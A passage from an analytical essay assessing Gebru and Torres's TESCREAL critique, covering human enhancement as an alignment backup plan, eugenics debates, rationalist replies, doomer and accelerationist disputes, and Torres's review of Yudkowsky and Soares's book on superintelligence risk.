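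GeneSmith and kman offer gene-edited children as a "backup plan" in case researchers can't solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They suggest that a generation of geniuses might solve it. But they think AI will probably have taken over the world before such children grow up, and they expect gene editing to matter only in the 10–20% of possible futures where something delays superintelligence.

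Yudkowsky holds a similar view. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares invite biotech researchers to work on enhancing human intelligence. They argue in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* that people, unlike machines, come "pre-aligned" because they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. The LessWrong writer TsviBT writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky regards enhancement as perhaps the main way out, provided the world first delays AGI.

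TsviBT's own case there borrows a test from Bostrom, which is to consider whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk of human extinction. TsviBT thinks it would not, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so raising it would probably help. The first claim is less obvious than it looks, because a less intelligent species might never manage to build AGI.

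Others doubt that the plan could work in time, or at all. In a March 2026 post, *New cause area*, TsviBT urged effective altruists to fund this work. A commenter objected that an enhanced child born today would need 20–25 years to become a researcher, which seems a strong objection if AGI is near. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) raises the worry that the plan amounts to creating a successor species, whose values people would also have to align.

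### Whether free choice is enough

Many defenders say this is not eugenics, because parents would choose freely. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, TsviBT calls that answer too easy and imagines a government that pays light-skinned people to have children. Such a policy would coerce nobody and prevent no births, but TsviBT thinks it would still be wrong in the way eugenics was wrong.

TsviBT thinks the fault in eugenics lies in what the essay calls the Eugenical Maxim. The maxim holds that some traits are good for a child to be born with and others bad, that these traits matter enormously because there will be so many children, and that "we" should therefore see to it that children get the good ones. TsviBT agrees that some traits are better than others, and counts high intelligence among the good ones, but rejects the conclusion that "we" should decide which ones children get. TsviBT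 compares this to speech, where some things are better to say than others, but that doesn't justify a ministry to make people say them. TsviBT's alternative, "genomic emancipation", would let parents choose for their own child and keep the state out except in extreme cases.

By this standard, *How to Make Superbabies* is hard to defend. GeneSmith and kman want to focus humanity's "collective genetic endowment into a single generation" and have that generation work on humanity's most dangerous problem. TsviBT lists a similar goal among those of historical eugenicists, which is to benefit society through people with desirable traits. The standard also poses some difficulty for TsviBT, since *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, an appeal for the project that publishes the essay, gives lower risk from AI as one of the main reasons to develop the technology.

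A benefit to society can be a reason to develop something without being a reason to impose it. Governments fund universities, for example, but leave people free not to enrol. However, the freedom to refuse might be hard to protect if many people believed that everyone's life depended on producing enough geniuses. TsviBT recognises this danger in general terms, writing that large social benefits tend to make coercion seem justified.

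Other defenders object that the word "eugenics" is too broad. The LessWrong post *[Request]: Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* illustrates this with the Holocaust and swiping right on an attractive person. Quillette points out that Anomaly uses the word for things like screening embryos or choosing a spouse with the children in mind. These defenders have a point, because the word doesn't explain what is wrong with a case like the one Alexander describes in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A couple tests five embryos and implants the one with the lowest predicted risk of type 2 diabetes, which cuts the child's risk from 30% to 20%.

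Torres expects liberal eugenics to turn out illiberal. In Truthdig, Torres predicts that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, societies would become more homogeneous, liberty would suffer, and global inequality and white supremacy would deepen. Because this is a forecast, the good intentions of today's parents and bloggers can't refute it, and offensive emails from the 1990s do little to support it.

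TsviBT offers some of the better support for the claim, warning that effective reproductive technology would give authoritarian governments a stronger reason to impose it, and that the old eugenic logic will find more support once people value influencing their children's genes. TsviBT also worries that stigma could pressure parents even without a law. In the discussion *Author of much discussed forum piece defending eugenics*, someone cautiously in favour of enhancement raises a different concern, that the walls between a well-meaning contrarian and a neo-Nazi "seem to get very thin" among active campaigners for enhancement. The guest list at Manifest makes this concern hard to dismiss.

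### From heredity to AGI

Gebru and Torres need more than this to explain why companies build AGI. The resemblance between AGI and eugenic ideals is clearest in the cosmist Goertzel, who, according to Globaia, set out to create "transhuman AGI" as a successor to humanity. Gebru and Torres could also argue that the idea of superintelligence rests on an assumption borrowed from IQ testing, that minds can be ranked on one scale. But a person can worry about a machine that outperforms people at most tasks without an opinion about IQ.

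Rationalists interested in heredity mostly favour enhancing people over building AGI. GeneSmith and kman think it "kind of nuts" that enhancing people isn't humanity's primary plan, ahead of building machines that nobody may be able to control. Yudkowsky wants AGI stopped and people enhanced instead. Vesoulis reports in *Unnatural Selection* that technologists and investors worried about AI are funding companies that aim to optimise embryos. To show that eugenic attitudes drive the AGI projects, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about the people who set those projects' goals, and Alexander's emails and Manifest's guest list don't provide it.

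## How rationalists and other critics answered the grouping

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who published an early reply in June 2023, write as left-wing futurists, not as rationalists. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a progressive think tank, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. Their essay called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory. They thought Gebru and Torres had imagined a clique of Silicon Valley elites behind philosophies that contradict one another, and had ignored each philosophy's progressive wing. They shared some of the criticisms, especially of the elites, but feared that condemning the philosophies together would discourage people from thinking about the future at all.

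The doctrines do conflict. Goertzel, for example, wants to build a successor to humanity, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from trying. But conflicting doctrines can belong to one tradition, as Catholicism and Calvinism do, so the conflict doesn't refute the grouping. The point about progressive wings is a stronger objection, and it applies to the claim about eugenics. If egalitarian transhumanists exist, people can hold transhumanist ideas without the old prejudices, and Gebru and Torres have to show who holds both.

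"Conspiracy theory" seems the wrong name for what Gebru and Torres wrote, because conspirators coordinate in secret and most of the evidence in the essay comes from published essays and news reports. When effective altruists discussed the essay online, one commenter said that cosmism was a stretch but that the other overlaps were obvious, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom fitted every other label the commenter listed, from transhumanist to effective altruist. The commenter also thought that putting people in an unflattering category was ordinary politics. Another agreed that TESCREAL was real and added that it was mostly good. Hughes and Sennesh were still criticizing the acronym in 2025, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

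### What Brennan concedes and disputes

A fuller reply came from inside the rationalist community in June 2024, when Brennan published an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about what to do with AI, share assumptions that an outsider would find startling, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon get very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, and would need "liberal democracy" explained before either party made sense. Brennan thinks the word TESCREAL can help a newcomer to Silicon Valley in the same way.

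The comparison also shows that such a word can't explain disagreements within the group it names. Republicans and Democrats are both liberal democrats, which explains why they hold elections but not why a Republican votes for a tax cut that Democrats vote against. Similarly, the premises that Yudkowsky shares with Andreessen can explain why both men think AGI matters, but not why only Andreessen wants to build it.

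Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it, and so treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may well be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism.

Torres has an answer to this, though apparently not one written for Brennan. In a list of frequently asked questions posted at about the time Brennan's essay was circulating, Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. Torres doesn't count effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the First Monday paper, which counts anyone who appears to endorse any of the ideologies.

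The answer also makes it harder to justify including rationalism in the acronym. If effective altruists with no interest in AGI or longtermism are not TESCREALists, then presumably neither is a LessWrong regular who comes for the posts on cognitive bias. Other regulars would count as TESCREALists because of their views on AGI and the far future, which other letters in the acronym already cover.

Much of the rest of the essay is about Torres's politics. Torres has called on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan replies that half of all children used to die before the age of 15 and that premature babies depend on machines. Brennan concludes that Torres and the TESCREALists differ only about what utopia should look like. This criticism is reasonable if Torres meant the remark literally, but it doesn't affect whether rationalists belong in the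 bundle.

In December 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made fun of the grouping by saying "I've never in my life met a cosmist" and adding that he was apparently great friends with them. Brennan had already called cosmism a near-synonym for Extropianism. Cosmism seems to be the weakest part of the grouping, but Gebru and Torres could drop it without weakening their argument much. Habryka's joke doesn't address the ties between rationalists and effective altruists, or the fact that LessWrong's founder had earlier founded the Singularity Institute.

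### Doomers and accelerationists

Anyone who puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen in one movement has to account for the hostility between them. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the 20-year-old charged with the attack had named Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, said that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed the accelerationists. Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

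Torres calls the disagreement between the two camps a family dispute, and has argued since 2023 that they share a vision of the future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. The logic is sound, because people with the same values can want opposite policies if they estimate the risk differently. Suppose two people both believe that a superintelligence under human control would bring paradise. One puts the risk of extinction at 1% and wants to hurry. The other puts it at 99.5%, the figure that Lee Konstantinou gives for Yudkowsky in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, and wants to stop.

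More recently, Torres has attributed the difference to timing. They told Religion News Service that many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence in the near future, while supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, think it is. E/acc is a movement for rapid, unregulated AI development that arose partly to mock effective altruists' caution. It has no letter in the acronym, but Torres includes it in the bundle because both groups want to colonise space and build "a sprawling, multigalactic civilization".

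Brennan told the same reporter that grouping Andreessen with the rationalists feels dishonest. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to transform the world the way the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety think it could either kill everyone or make them immortal inside a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. If so, the camps disagree about what AGI would be as well as about the odds. But this is hard to reconcile with Brennan's essay, in which Brennan wrote that both men expect the future to get very strange very quickly. Brennan also still sees a resemblance between the camps, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

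Torres is probably right, then, that the two camps have a lot in common. But the shared vision can't explain the race to build AGI if it leads one person to build and another to demand a worldwide ban. They choose differently because they disagree about a factual question, how dangerous AGI is. Brennan makes a similar point about longtermism, arguing that people who think AI might end humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

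The argument that the doomers' warnings hurried AGI along is stronger. Konstantinou reports that Shane Legg of DeepMind first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk, which lends some support to Gebru's remark that Legg belongs to the bundle. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI", and once said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. These reports are much better evidence than a shared hope of reaching the stars, because they concern people who set the goals of AGI projects.

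This evidence, however, is more about Yudkowsky than about rationalism. He was already trying to bring about the Singularity in 2000, nine years before he opened LessWrong. Someone could learn from him to take superintelligence seriously without learning anything about Bayesian reasoning, and those who went on to build AGI rejected the conclusion he eventually reached.

### The charge of a hidden agenda

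Torres returned to Yudkowsky in October 2025 with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with present knowledge, and they call for a worldwide halt. In the review, published in Truthdig as *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses them of secretly wanting to build a controllable superintelligence as quickly as possible and have posthumans replace us.

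They do want superintelligence eventually. Torres quotes a footnote in a 2024 report from MIRI, their research institute, which says that failing to build it someday "would be tragic". But they haven't kept this secret. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that humanity should build superintelligence "someday". A footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that both men want people to enhance their own minds first, for instance by uploading them to computers, and then have "smarter (trans)humans" work out how to align AI. The book itself mentions enhancement in its thirteenth chapter, according to another page of the website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*

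The phrase "as quickly as possible" is misleading. MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend backing off from superintelligence "for the foreseeable future", and in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they suggest that even enhanced researchers might need decades to solve alignment. They want superintelligence quickly only if it is first shown to be safe.

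Torres has a stronger case about what the book leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares write in it that humanity "could still decide not to build it", which most readers would probably take to mean never. Konstantinou, who rejects transhumanism but takes the warning about AI seriously, agrees that they play down their transhumanism to build a coalition. Yudkowsky and Soares say the subject doesn't seem important for the book's core argument.

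They are right as a matter of logic, since whether a superintelligence built today would kill everyone doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to build later. But the answer is less satisfactory politically, because someone who joins a campaign to stop superintelligence may want to know that its leaders hope humanity will build it one day. The website partly addresses this by telling possible allies that they can oppose human enhancement and still work to shut down AI development.

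Torres's most serious accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species survives. The review distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which Homo sapiens dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction. The best evidence is what Yudkowsky told Daniel Faggella, whom Torres describes as an outright extinctionist. If sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, Yudkowsky said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this isn't the choice we face. But most people would presumably refuse the trade-off even as a hypothetical, and Torres is right to report the remark.

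Torres makes too much of another remark, in which Yudkowsky imagines that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres takes this to mean eliminating humanity, but Yudkowsky is describing a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun", and in the same conversation he sees a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrades to their brains. He doubts whether it would be ethical to have unenhanced children once there was an alternative, and compares this to deliberately having a "crippled child". Torres can fairly call that eugenic, and the comparison is ugly, but he isn't wishing for anyone to die. He and Soares write on the website that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right".

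Part of the dispute is about personal identity. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met. Brennan evidently thinks that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan, but said Torres is allowed to disagree. If Brennan is right, our species could end without anybody dying, because each person would have turned into something else. If uploading only makes a copy, the same process could kill everyone. The review doesn't argue for either view, although its charge that these transhumanists favour extinction depends partly on which is right.

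Torres wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, though Torres doesn't think anybody is close to building one. Torres differs from them on whether anyone could ever control it. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to perpetual motion because a program that keeps rewriting itself would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each version was as safe as the last. The comparison is suggestive, but Torres cites no law about AI comparable to the well-tested physical laws that perpetual motion would violate.

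For now, Torres and Yudkowsky want governments to do much the same thing. Brennan pointed out in 2024 that Torres criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even nuclear powers, but also supported a moratorium. Brennan had no idea how anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of force. Torres could reply that the two of them want the ban for different reasons. But the best-known rationalist is trying to end the race to AGI, and that should matter in a theory about what drives it.

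### The term in 2026

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service in 2026 that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit the story. He said the idea has received little serious intellectual engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the term is still relatively new and that people increasingly use it. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be upset about such a dangerous and often racist movement.

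This answers Lazar's complaint about the tone but not his more important one about the history. Gebru herself places the deep-learning pioneers Hinton and Bengio outside the bundle. The ideologies might still explain why companies aim at AGI, but they can't explain most of the research that made AGI seem possible.

Torres also described TESCREAL to the reporter as a "secular religion". The post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies this kind of analysis to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about millenarianism to Christian and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if the post is right about the language's origins, they are no better a reason to reject Gebru and Torres's conclusions than Julian Huxley's eugenics is to reject LessWrong's.

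Some researchers now treat the argument as established. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The paper cites Gebru and Torres for the view that much of the AI safety movement descends intellectually from first-wave eugenics, and infers that the neglect of anti-Blackness is "not an accident". Elsewhere it states without attribution that the field is "deeply connected to eugenics".

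The analysis doesn't test that explanation, and part of the result follows from the method. The model had to put each paper in exactly one category. The definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, while the definition of AI safety covered misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally count as ethics. Silva and Oduro, who wrote the paper, could fairly reply that they adopted the field's own definition of safety and that they object to its narrowness. But the counts would be the same if safety researchers had left discrimination to colleagues who already specialised in it, or if their funders cared more about catastrophes. Tracing the neglect to eugenics would require examining how those researchers and funders chose their subjects.
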